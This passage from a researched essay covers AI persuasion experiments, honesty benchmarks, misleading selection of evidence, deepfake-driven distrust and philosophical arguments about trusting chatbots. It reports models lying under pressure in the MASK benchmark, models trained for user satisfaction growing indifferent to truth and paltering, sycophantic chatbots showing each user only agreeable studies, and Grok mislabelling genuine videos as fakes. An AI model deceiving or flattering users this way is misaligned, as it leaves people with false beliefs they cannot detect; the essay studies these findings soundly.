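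The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

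The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, but this comparison uses the averages of only 13 groups, and persuaders who make more claims usually make more accurate ones too. The researchers' other results are stronger evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The automated system that checked the claims will have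 made some mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain such a weak relationship.

These results suggest that listeners do little to reward a persuader for accuracy. They do not show that persuasive AI has to be inaccurate, since some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. The conversations would have been one-sided even if every claim had been accurate, because the researchers had told the AI which side to argue. A listener who hears 37 true claims for a policy and none against it is in much the same position as the reader who sees four favourable studies.

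The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three studies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation may matter little in the long run, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

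### Testing whether models say what they believe

A model that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date is inaccurate, but not lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests honesty separately from accuracy. It first uses a neutral prompt about a fact to find out what the model treats as true. It then pressures the model to say something else and compares the two answers.

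*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure that the test applies across more than 1,500 examples. In one kind, the model is given facts in private and encouraged to tell the user a false story. In others, it is asked to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or defend a false statement it has already made.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that even the leading models of the time often lied under pressure. Their test measures what models do when someone pushes them to lie, not how often they lie to ordinary users. In many of its scenarios, the person giving the instructions would deserve much of the blame. Ren and colleagues also improved honesty with fairly simple methods, including changing the models' internal activity, so newer models may well do better.

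Liang and colleagues measured something slightly different, which is whether a model's claims depend on its beliefs at all. They estimated the probability that a model assigned to a statement, recorded whether it asserted the statement, and calculated the correlation r between the two. Their "Bullshit Index" is:

index = 1 − |r|

The index is close to 0 if a model asserts what it believes and denies what it disbelieves (r close to 1), or if it consistently says the opposite of what it believes (r close to −1), because a liar has to keep track of the truth. The index approaches 1 only when the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Training for user satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting what they knew, without becoming much more confused about the products. This resembles the indifference to truth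 that Pritchard describes, except that these models had the relevant information and did not use it.

A model that shows the user only the four favourable studies could still pass any test that compares its statements with its beliefs, because it would believe everything it said. To catch this, a test has to compare the whole answer with what the model left out. Liang and colleagues tried to detect such palters with an AI judge, which agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time across the kinds of misleading language they studied. But individual people agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. If people cannot agree on which answers are misleading, their ratings are a poor way to train models to avoid misleading answers.

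### When a selection misleads

One objection is that all communication is selective. No doctor tells a patient everything she knows, and a chatbot that described every study on every question would be useless. People also routinely leave out facts that don't suit them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a fair test would compare AI with what people would otherwise hear.

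This is right about the comparison, but it does not make every selection equally innocent. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that people who read letters of recommendation expect exaggeration and allow for it, so an inflated letter need not deceive anyone. The same four studies can likewise justify very different conclusions, depending on what the reader knows about how the writer chose them. Suppose that the writer wants to show four favourable studies and will do so whenever it can find at least four:

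| What the reader knows | Confidence that the treatment works |
|---|---|
| Only four studies exist, and all are favourable | 97% |
| The writer picked four favourable studies out of ten | 74% |
| The writer picked four favourable studies out of thirty | 50% |
| Ten studies exist, and exactly four are favourable | 16% |

With ten studies to choose from, the writer would find at least four favourable ones about 99% of the time if the treatment works and 35% of the time if it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 2.8, so the four studies are still some evidence that it works. With thirty to choose from, the writer would nearly always find four either way, so the four would be almost no evidence.

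A selection misleads when the reader takes it for a fair picture of the evidence and would reach a different conclusion if she saw the rest. This standard is close to Tarsney's definition of deception, but it also considers what the reader believes about the selection. A chatbot can still leave out a great deal, such as studies that would not change the answer, and it can give less space to weak studies if it explains why. The need to be brief rarely justifies a misleading selection. "Four of ten studies favour the treatment" is shorter than a description of the four, and it gives the reader all the information she needs to reach 16%.

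The standard also explains why strategic framing by a chatbot can be worse than the same framing by a known advocate. A juror can discount a barrister's speech because she knows which side he is on. Cheng and colleagues' participants described a flattering AI as objective, so they had no reason to discount anything. A sycophantic chatbot may also favour whichever side the user is already on. If one user hopes the treatment works and another doubts it, the chatbot could show the first only the four favourable studies and the second only the six unfavourable ones. Neither user would have read a false sentence, but if they took these studies for the whole record, the first would be 97% confident that the treatment works and the second less than 1% confident.

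## How deception turns into distrust of reliable people and sources

A patient who discovers that a chatbot showed her only the favourable studies will probably trust it less, with good reason. But she may also trust people and sources less even though they never misled her. She may doubt honest medical websites because they resemble the answer that fooled her. She may be more likely to believe a politician who dismisses a genuine recording of himself as a fake. She may also think less of a colleague who admits to using a chatbot, or accuse a colleague of using one who never has.

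### Losing trust in the system that deceived

How much one error should lower a user's trust in a chatbot depends on what the user already knows about it. Suppose a new user thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. A poor chatbot is eight times as likely to make an error (40% against 5%), so after seeing one she should be about 89% confident that hers is poor. She should now expect it to be right 64% of the time, down from 77.5%. Someone who has checked 200 similar answers and found 190 right should hardly react to one more error, because it lowers the chatbot's record only from 95% to 94.5%.

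Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that users lose trust in this way only if they find out about the errors. A user who never notices them will go on trusting the chatbot and may then distrust genuine evidence because the chatbot wrongly calls it fake.

### When distrust spreads to honest sources

Warning people about AI may make them suspicious even if they haven't been deceived. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of Doubt* with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce fake political news. Another watched a similar video about making art, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news headlines, each with a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four of the items were genuine and four were AI-generated fakes.

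People who had watched the video about fake news called more items fake than those who had watched nothing. The increase was equivalent to going from 50% of the items to about 54%. It did not seem limited to the fakes, and the video did not make people better at telling genuine items from fake ones, a task at which participants overall were barely better than chance.

This evidence is fairly weak. The increase was statistically significant when the researchers treated each person's eight answers as independent, but the groups did not clearly differ when they compared each person's overall tendency to answer "fake". Still, Tulin and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which warnings or media literacy lessons lowered belief in genuine news as well as false news. In some, belief in false news fell more, so people became somewhat better at telling the two apart.

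A general rise in suspicion can reduce false beliefs without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose that a reader believes 80% of the true stories she sees and 60% of the false ones, which gives her a discrimination of 0.2. After a warning, she believes 70% of the true stories and 50% of the false ones, so her discrimination is still 0.2. The effect on her beliefs depends on how many of the stories are false:

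| 100 stories | Warning | True stories believed | False stories believed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 true, 50 false | Before | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 50 true, 50 false | After | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| 90 true, 10 false | Before | 72 | 6 | 76 |
| 90 true, 10 false | After | 63 | 5 | 68 |

The warning would look successful in both settings if a study counted only false beliefs. But when 90 of the 100 stories are true, she loses nine true beliefs to avoid one false one. That is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than nine times as much harm as a true one does good. This may hold for advice about medicines, but it seems unlikely for most news.

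A warning could improve her discrimination and still make her judge fewer stories correctly. If she came to believe 75% of the true stories and 45% of the false ones, her discrimination would rise to 0.3. But with 90 true stories and 10 false ones, she would judge 73 correctly, down from 76.

Half of the items in the Canadian experiment were fake, but Tulin and colleagues cite estimates that the vast majority of the news people normally see is accurate. Similarly, Chadwick (2022) argues in *Breaking Democracy* that most people in everyday life assume others are telling the truth and are usually right, although this leaves them open to determined liars. An experiment therefore has to measure belief in genuine items too, as *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) does by testing its training on both real and fake images.

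Losing trust in honest sources can still be rational. Suppose fraudulent sites rise from 5% to 20% of the health websites a reader finds, and she cannot tell them from the honest ones. She should lower her confidence that any one site is honest from 95% to 80%. The honest sites are as accurate as before, so her extra distrust of them is misplaced, but she has good reason for it. She has no such reason to doubt her hospital's website if she can recognise it by its address.

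### Whether doubt sends readers to newspapers they trust

Readers who doubt what they see online might turn to sources with a good reputation. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which pictures AI had generated. The other asked where pictures had been taken. Readers answered 88% of the location questions correctly but only 28% of the AI questions, where guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

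The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and slightly lowered their trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about. Trust in the newspaper itself fell by 0.02 points, from about 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3. But these readers visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the other group over the next three days. After five months, the share who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, which Campante and colleagues describe as a drop of about a third in the cancellation rate.

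The researchers explain that people can use a source more while trusting it less, if they lose even more trust in the alternatives. For example, a reader might lower her estimate of a newspaper's accuracy from 95% to 93% and her estimate for social media from 70% to 50%. The newspaper's advantage would grow from 25 points to 43. The survey only partly supports this explanation. Trust fell by about 0.05 points for Instagram and the tabloid *Bild*, but only by 0.02 for TikTok, the same as for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. However, trust in TikTok was already so low that it had little room to fall.

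This is encouraging for good newspapers, but the participants already trusted this one almost completely. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a reader of a conspiracy website would switch to a better source. He might return to the website more often, because he trusts it. Giving readers the quiz may also have improved their opinion of the newspaper. The quiz's effect on concern seems to have been temporary, since Campante and colleagues found none when they surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026.

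### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. According to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, they predicted that people would believe such lies more readily as they learned how realistic deepfakes had become.

Part of this dividend can arise even when people reason well. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe. If he did, there is a 20% chance that a video of it will appear. When convincing fakes were rare, the chance of such a video appearing if he was innocent might have been 0.2%. A video would have been 100 times as likely if he was guilty, so seeing one should have raised her confidence in his guilt to 92%. If convincing fakes become common enough to raise the 0.2% to 5%, a video is only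 four times as likely if he is guilty, and her confidence should rise to just 31%. A guilty politician then benefits from her justified doubt about a genuine video.

His claim that the video is fake should add little to her doubt, because a guilty man would make it as readily as an innocent one. Denying it may still make him look better than saying nothing, since an innocent man would rarely stay silent.

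Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured the effect of such claims in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real incidents in which a politician who has since left office made embarrassing or insensitive remarks. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician claimed the story was false or the video was a deepfake. One version emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

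Among participants who had read about the incident, the response about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with no response, and the response that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Blaming opponents raised support most among members of the politician's own party, but it also raised support among members of the other party.

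One experiment asked participants directly whether the politician had really made the remarks. Among those who saw no response from him, 44% believed that he had, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw him deny it. Of the participants who stopped believing the story, more became unsure than rejected it. A liar may therefore benefit from making people unsure that the evidence is real, even if he doesn't persuade them that it is fake. But the earlier experiments, which asked about belief less clearly, found no significant change in belief.

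The claims were much less effective against video. They did not raise support in three of four tests. In the other test, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. The claims also did not lower trust in the news media in general, although only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no such claim trusted the media.

It is unclear how much of the liar's dividend depends on people's fear of fakes. Calling the story fake worked better than silence or an apology, but Schiff and colleagues describe it as only "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Much of the gain may therefore come from the denial itself. The results for video may also be out of date, because participants in 2022 had less reason to think anyone could fake a convincing video.

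A defendant can benefit from falsely claiming that evidence is fake, even if the judges reject the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who sees a video of himself giving an unlawful order and replies that someone cloned his voice. The prosecution may then have to spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that human rights groups already verify genuine footage in advance because they expect such challenges.

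### Two genuine recordings dismissed in 2026

People can also reject genuine evidence when nobody who appears in it has urged them to. On 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a video address. A blurry still seemed to show six fingers on one hand, and rumours spread that he was dead and that the video was AI-generated. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one post on X about the fingers drew nearly five million views.

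Fact-checkers soon established that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm. But Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the hand had six fingers and called this a classic sign of AI. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself in a café, showing five fingers on each hand. According to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026), the café used photographs and surveillance footage to confirm to Reuters that he had been there.

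Many viewers still did not believe the video. They pointed out that the coffee in Netanyahu's cup stayed still and that his pocket seemed to jump. Chowdhury attributes such oddities to heavy video compression. Grok labelled this video a deepfake too. The human rights organisation WITNESS asked three independent teams of experts to examine it, and they found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. When Netanyahu posted a third video, viewers said a ring vanished from his finger.

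In this case, people's misplaced trust in Grok gave them an apparent reason to distrust genuine footage. Poor video quality probably made the footage easier to reject. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that distortions can make a video less credible, so a compressed recording of a real event could look less convincing than a clean fake.

Some initial suspicion was reasonable. PolitiFact reports that another video, which showed signs of AI generation, depicted a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble. But people's doubt eventually stopped depending on the evidence. An analyst told Chowdhury that when people learned the claim about six fingers was wrong, they moved on to the next supposed clue.

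In the other case, *“That's AI” (It Isn’t)* reports that people who thought they were fighting misinformation dismissed real footage as AI-generated. Federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, on 24 January 2026. The News Movement, a news organisation, later published footage it had filmed eleven days before the shooting, in which Pretti broke a taillight on the agents' vehicle and an agent pulled him to the ground. The BBC matched Pretti's face, his family's spokesperson confirmed his identity, and a lawyer at the scene had filmed the same incident. The lawyer's recording is especially strong evidence, because a forger would have had to produce two matching videos.

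People can also reject a fake recording for a bad reason. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording that a news presenter had tweeted as evidence against Sudan's General al-Burhan. Commenters generally distrusted the tweet, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most commenters judged it by whether it fitted their political views. Their distrust was well placed but not justified, because the same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording with an unwelcome message.

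### Penalties for disclosing AI use, and false accusations

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trust someone less when that person discloses using AI for their work. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysing data and making art, and participants judged supervisors, subordinates and professors, among others.

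Schilke and Reimann found that the trust penalty for disclosing AI use persisted when the disclosure was worded differently, whether it was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew about the AI use. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. The researchers explain it by legitimacy, meaning whether people regard a way of working as proper. But their findings suggest that people who hide their AI use and get caught lose even more trust, the University of Arizona reports.

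Disclosing the use of AI does not always lower trust. Li and Aral found that labelling search answers as AI-generated made almost no difference to trust, and *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some kinds of disclosure about AI in news writing lowered readers' trust. One possible reason is that readers do not expect a particular person to have written a search answer, whereas a student expects her professor to have written the comments on her essay.

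Disclosure of AI use can be a good reason to trust a piece of work less. If a lawyer says a chatbot drafted his brief, the judge has reason to check its citations. But the lawyer has also given some evidence of his honesty, and the judge should compare him with lawyers who say nothing, some of whom will also have used a chatbot.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 writers use AI and that half of those 60 disclose it. The 70 writers who say nothing include 30 who used AI, or 43%. A reader who trusts only these 70 penalises the 30 users who were honest and rewards the 30 who concealed their use. If the penalty discourages disclosure and only six users admit to using AI, 54 of the 94 silent writers will have used it, or 57%. By punishing disclosure, readers make it harder to find out who has used AI.

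Distrust can also harm people who have never used AI. Suppose AI wrote 20 of 100 essays, and a teacher suspects 70% of those 20 and 20% of the 80 that students wrote themselves. She will accuse 14 students correctly and 16 wrongly. If she becomes more suspicious of every essay, and suspects 80% of the AI essays and 30% of the others, she will accuse 16 students correctly and 24 wrongly. She has caught two more cheats and accused eight more innocent students, but she is no better at telling AI essays from student essays.

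### The dilemma of AI-mediated communication

AI systems now write or edit many of the messages people send each other, which researchers call AI-mediated communication. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, argue that this seems to lower people's trust in what others tell them on social media. Some of this loss of trust is warranted. If a man posts a chatbot's explanation of a new tax rule he doesn't understand, his readers should trust it less than an explanation he worked out himself.

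Other losses of trust are unwarranted. A woman might use a chatbot to correct her English before posting about her illness. If readers notice the chatbot's style and doubt her account of her symptoms, they trust her less than she deserves. Philosophers call this epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge.

Both posts may arouse the same suspicion, and readers often cannot tell which kind they are reading. Sahebi and Formosa conclude that readers must either trust such messages as much as usual and risk being gullible, or trust them all less and risk treating honest people unjustly. The earlier arithmetic included only the reader's loss from rejecting a true story, but the person who told it suffers too.

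The dilemma is hardest to escape when readers have only the message and must accept or reject all of it. Often they can accept part of it. They can believe the woman's description of her symptoms, which she knows at first hand, and still check the dose of medicine she recommends, which may have come from the chatbot. They can also ask her where she got the dose before they decide. But this takes effort, and people scrolling through hundreds of posts will not do it for most of them.

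### Whether the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. According to Tulin and colleagues, the three thought AI was unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of disinformation. Some later evidence supports their scepticism. The German readers' extra concern about misinformation did not seem to last, and few people on the Sudanese thread appear to have accepted the sharer's account of the fake recording.

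The claim about quantity is harder to defend in 2026. *AI fakes on Minneapolis and Venezuela are spreading like wildfire* (Gooch, 2026) describes AI-generated videos about major news events that have reached millions of people. One shows an invented scene of airport security stopping a Somali woman with a suitcase full of welfare money. Tulin and colleagues also cite evidence that generative AI has increased the scale of some propaganda campaigns. As for quality, readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* could hardly tell AI-generated pictures from real ones even in early 2025.

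The sceptics can fairly reply that watching a video doesn't mean believing it. Many people who watched the airport video may have recognised it as fake, and many who believed it may already have held the opinion of Somali immigrants that it conveyed. None of this evidence shows that people hold more false beliefs about the news than they did before generative AI.

But people can lose trust in genuine evidence even if fakes deceive very few of them. Knowing that convincing fakes were possible was enough for Netanyahu's critics to reject his videos. The disinformation researcher Alan Jagolinzer told Gooch that false claims of fakery are arguably more insidious than fake videos that people believe.

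If the sceptics are right that disinformation is rare, general warnings about AI are especially likely to do harm, because most of the stories that newly suspicious readers reject will be true. Their argument is therefore a reason to worry less about AI deception and more about the distrust that alarm about it can cause.

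## Whether trust in a generative system can be justified at all

Alarm about AI deception can make people reject true information, but that does not mean they should trust chatbots. Pritchard argues that nobody should trust a generative system as a source of information, even one that is nearly always right. If he is correct, making chatbots more accurate would not be enough to justify trusting them.

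### Pritchard's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Trusting something involves relying on it, and relying on it is appropriate only if the outcome we want is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen.
2. A source can be reliable without being safe.
3. Generative systems are indifferent to truth, so their answers could easily be false even though most are true.
4. Knowledge also requires safety. Someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it.

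Pritchard concludes from the first three premises that generative systems do not deserve trust as sources of information. He adds the fourth to conclude that nobody gains knowledge just by trusting such a system.

To illustrate the second premise, he imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is reliable, but he thinks no sensible skydiver would trust it.

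Pritchard's other example is a lottery. A woman who believes her ticket has lost only because the odds against it were enormous is almost certainly right. But she does not know it, because her belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. She would know if she read the result in a respected newspaper, because such newspapers take great care to print the right numbers. He adds that we would be appalled if someone tore up our ticket merely because of the odds.

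To support the third premise, he mainly cites cases where systems invent facts, which he regards as evidence of the indifference to truth described earlier. He also describes systems that label one picture correctly but badly mislabel another that differs by a few pixels and looks identical to a human. These errors are more direct evidence of fragility, since such a tiny change was enough to cause them.

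Pritchard concedes that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI, as long as its output is not their only basis for belief. A user who expects invented facts and checks for them can form a belief that could not easily be false. He also leaves open whether later kinds of AI could deserve trust.

### Whether trust requires safety

The parachute is a persuasive example partly because one failure in a hundred jumps would be a terrible record. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a second parachute to ensure that failure could not easily happen, not because the first is unreliable. But the second parachute also makes total failure less likely. If each parachute fails independently on 1% of jumps, both will fail on only one jump in 10,000. The example therefore cannot show whether skydivers care about safety in Pritchard's sense or only about the odds.

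Suppose a skydiver had to choose between a parachute that opened 99.9% of the time, but only just, and one that opened 99% of the time without near misses. If she were certain of both figures, she should choose the first. In practice, the near misses would make her doubt the 99.9% figure, because a flaw that almost causes failure in good weather might cause it in bad weather. Fragility is therefore evidence about future reliability, not a separate requirement for justified trust.

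Two chatbots could also be right 99% of the time in different ways. The first always answers the same 99 questions out of 100 correctly and always gets the other one wrong. The second gets any question wrong on one attempt in a hundred, at random. All of the second chatbot's answers are fragile, unlike most of the first's. But a user can largely overcome this fragility by asking three times and taking the majority answer, which would be wrong only about three times in 10,000, whereas asking the first chatbot again would never expose its error.

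Safety is more convincing as a requirement for knowledge. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, and a newspaper misprints one result in 100,000. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that the ticket lost is less likely to be wrong than someone who reads the result in the newspaper. Most of us would still say that only the newspaper's reader knows the ticket lost. So Pritchard may be right that trusting a chatbot does not give people knowledge, but it is still sensible to act on some of its answers, just as it is sensible to plan on a ticket losing without knowing that it will.

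Pritchard's standard can also count against human experts. If a tired pharmacist reads a label correctly but could easily have misread it, her customer's belief about the dose is not safe. Pritchard answers that experts make a different kind of error, because an honest expert is trying to be accurate. That matters for blame, but it does not show that experts go wrong less easily. He would have to compare people and systems on the same questions to show that.

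Trying to be accurate can still make an expert safer to rely on. A pharmacist who feels unsure can stop and look up the dose, so she may avoid errors in the cases where they are most likely. A chatbot that guesses when it lacks an answer does not have this protection. But the difference is one of degree, and developers could reduce it by training systems to decline or search when uncertain.

### Which answers could easily be false

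Pritchard judges generative AI as a whole, but some of its answers could much more easily have been wrong than others. A chatbot that invents a different birthday for the same person each time it is asked may still name the capital of France correctly however the user words the question, in which case the user's belief that Paris is the capital could hardly have been false.

Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, face a similar problem. In *Over what range should reliabilists measure reliability?*, Stefan Buijsman asks how wide a range of cases they should count. He uses machine learning because we have unusually detailed information about how often algorithms are right. For example, a chatbot might correctly answer 99% of questions on grammar and 20% of those on obscure legal doctrines. If a user asks equal numbers of both, it is right about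 60% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show how reliable it is on either subject.

The range can also be too narrow. If we count only this question on this occasion, a lucky guess is right 100% of the time. A sensible range is one the user can recognise before she knows whether the answer is right, such as "spelling" or "the tax rules of my country". Pritchard could fairly reply that someone whose only reason is "the chatbot said so" does not distinguish between such ranges. This is a good objection to indiscriminate trust, but not to trusting the chatbot about spelling because one knows it spells well.

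The third premise also infers fragility from indifference to the truth without enough support. A thermometer does not care about the truth, but a good one gives safe readings because its parts respond to the temperature. Pritchard says that generative AI resembles a thermometer more than a liar because it has no beliefs about what it presents. Another of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is a creationist who teaches evolution very well because her job requires it. He thinks that she betrays her pupils' trust, since she does not believe what she tells them, but that they can and should rely on her information. Her lessons are accurate because she follows accepted science, whatever she believes.

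Something similar could hold for a system that retrieves its sources. If ordinary software copies a passage from a legal database and displays it unchanged, the quotation is unlikely to be invented, even if the language model generates text without regard to truth. The model's summary could still be wrong, and the specialised legal tools described earlier made errors even after searching databases. How fragile a system's answers are depends on which parts are controlled by something outside the model, and researchers have to test for this.

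### Trustworthiness as fulfilling a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, hold that people and things are trustworthy to the extent that they have a strong disposition to meet their obligations, and that a system can be trustworthy without good will or commitments. AI systems have obligations in a modest sense, because their functions set standards for how they should work. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, so a heart that does not pump properly is malfunctioning.

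An artefact can get its function from its designer's intentions or from its history. Knives still exist partly because earlier knives cut well, so cutting is a knife's function whatever a particular designer intended. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as its designer intended, but it does not deserve trust, because such systems exist to recognise tumours. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the one that comes from history.

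This account explains why different systems need different qualities. Simion and Kelp think a system that scores creditworthiness should be explainable, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score. Explanations matter less for a diagnostic system if patients could not understand them. The standard also varies with context, so a system could be trustworthy enough for a casual question but not for a medical one.

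Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that Simion and Kelp's account extends beyond systems whose function is to represent something correctly, such as whether a patient has a tumour. One of his examples is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and it would then seem fully trustworthy on their account. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that it would be trustworthy only for keeping people watching, not for preventing belief in conspiracies.

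This reply is reasonable, but it leaves a difficult question about chatbots, which companies may keep offering because users like their answers rather than because they are true. The simulated shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained for user satisfaction might then be trustworthy for pleasing shoppers, but not for describing products. Simion and Kelp suggest a stricter standard. They argue that the practice of telling people things has the function of spreading knowledge, so it malfunctions when speakers do not know what they assert. If this standard applies to chatbots too, a confident guess is a failure even if the user enjoys it.

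A system can be trustworthy even though some people should not trust it. Kelp and Simion describe an impeccably trustworthy person whom a joker has surrounded with misleading evidence that she is untrustworthy. People who see only this evidence should not trust her. Whether a person's trust in a system is justified therefore depends on the person's evidence as well as on the system.

### Trust from a reliable assessment

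In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) holds that a user's confidence in a system is justified if and only if it results from a reliable process of assessment. Such a process usually makes people about as confident as they should be. The right level of confidence is the objective probability that the system is trustworthy, which he interprets as the chance that it still does what its designers said it would.

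Suppose that three hospitals use copies of one diagnostic system. Their patients differ and change over time, so some copies now work less well than others. One group of doctors reads recent audits, while another judges the system by its professional appearance:

| Chance that the copy still meets its standard | Doctor's confidence after reading an audit | Doctor's confidence from its appearance |
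|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% |
| 20% | 25% | 80% |

One of Ferrario's measures, leaving aside a scaling factor, scores each judgement as 1 minus its distance from the true probability. Judging by the audits scores 0.95 on average, and judging by appearance scores 0.67. In the first hospital, the doctor who judges by appearance is off by only ten points, but that is luck. Her confidence is not justified, because her colleagues who judge the same way are badly wrong.

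Ferrario recognises that users cannot run thousands of tests before they rely on a system. They can instead use certificates from auditors or regulators and summaries of other users' assessments, but these help only if they are accurate and recent. His account concerns confidence in the system as a whole, so a doctor who is rightly 90% confident that a system meets its standard still has to decide whether to believe its output about a particular patient.

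Ferrario admits that his account inherits the usual problems of externalism, the view that a person's justification can depend on facts she is unaware of. The man in an earlier example trusted a medical service because he liked the colour of its logo. If a regulator had secretly allowed only excellent services to use that colour, his way of choosing would be reliable, and Ferrario would have to call his confidence justified even though the man would have no idea why his choices turned out well. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* raises a related worry about "computational reliabilism", which justifies belief in a system's results by the rate at which they are true. Errors can have serious moral and legal consequences, so people who act on such results must assess the system rather than assume it is right. Similarly, a user seems to need some reason to think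 that her way of assessing a chatbot works.

### Schneider's doubts

Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, argues that chatbots fail by either standard of justification. They are not reliable enough for reliabilists, because they invent facts, flatter users and reproduce biases in their training data. They also fail the test of internalists, who think that a person must have access to what justifies her belief. Schneider lists four things that the user, or experts she has reason to trust, would have to know:

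- how the system produced the answer
- where its "reasons" came from, including the quality of its data
- that nobody had tampered with the system
- how to trace the cause of a wrong answer.

Ordinary users know none of these things, and Schneider doubts that experts can make up for that. Outside experts often cannot examine a company's model, and the company's own staff may have reasons to keep quiet about the model's defects. The citations she saw often had little to do with the paragraphs they accompanied, so readers could not use them to verify the text.

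Schneider based these concerns on chatbots available in August 2024, and her claim about reliability is the most likely to be out of date. That claim also needs to specify what kind of question it covers. Her four conditions are demanding even for human sources. A patient usually cannot reconstruct her doctor's reasoning or rule out that a drug company has influenced it. She can often check the doctor's licence and point to a record of successful treatment, but neither reveals how the doctor thinks.

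Perhaps the patient does not need to have all the grounds for trust herself. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) combines internalist and externalist ideas in a theory of how justification is spread across groups of people. A community might have good grounds for trusting its doctors because some members examine them and others investigate complaints, even though no single patient does both. This makes Schneider's worry about secrecy more specific. If only the developer can examine a chatbot, users depend on one party with an interest in the result.

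Her most original objection, which she calls the challenge of diachronic justification, is that a developer who changes a model's parameters technically creates a different system, so tests of the old version do not automatically apply to the new one. Users may not even know that anything has changed. The old tests still provide some evidence, because a small update may leave most answers unchanged. But an update could also make a chatbot better at law and worse at medicine, so its record is weaker evidence after each change until somebody tests it again.

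### Default trust and defeaters

Ferrario and Schneider both ask users to have grounds for their trust, but we often believe people without checking whether we have any. You know your date of birth only because somebody told you, and you probably accepted it as a child without asking for evidence.

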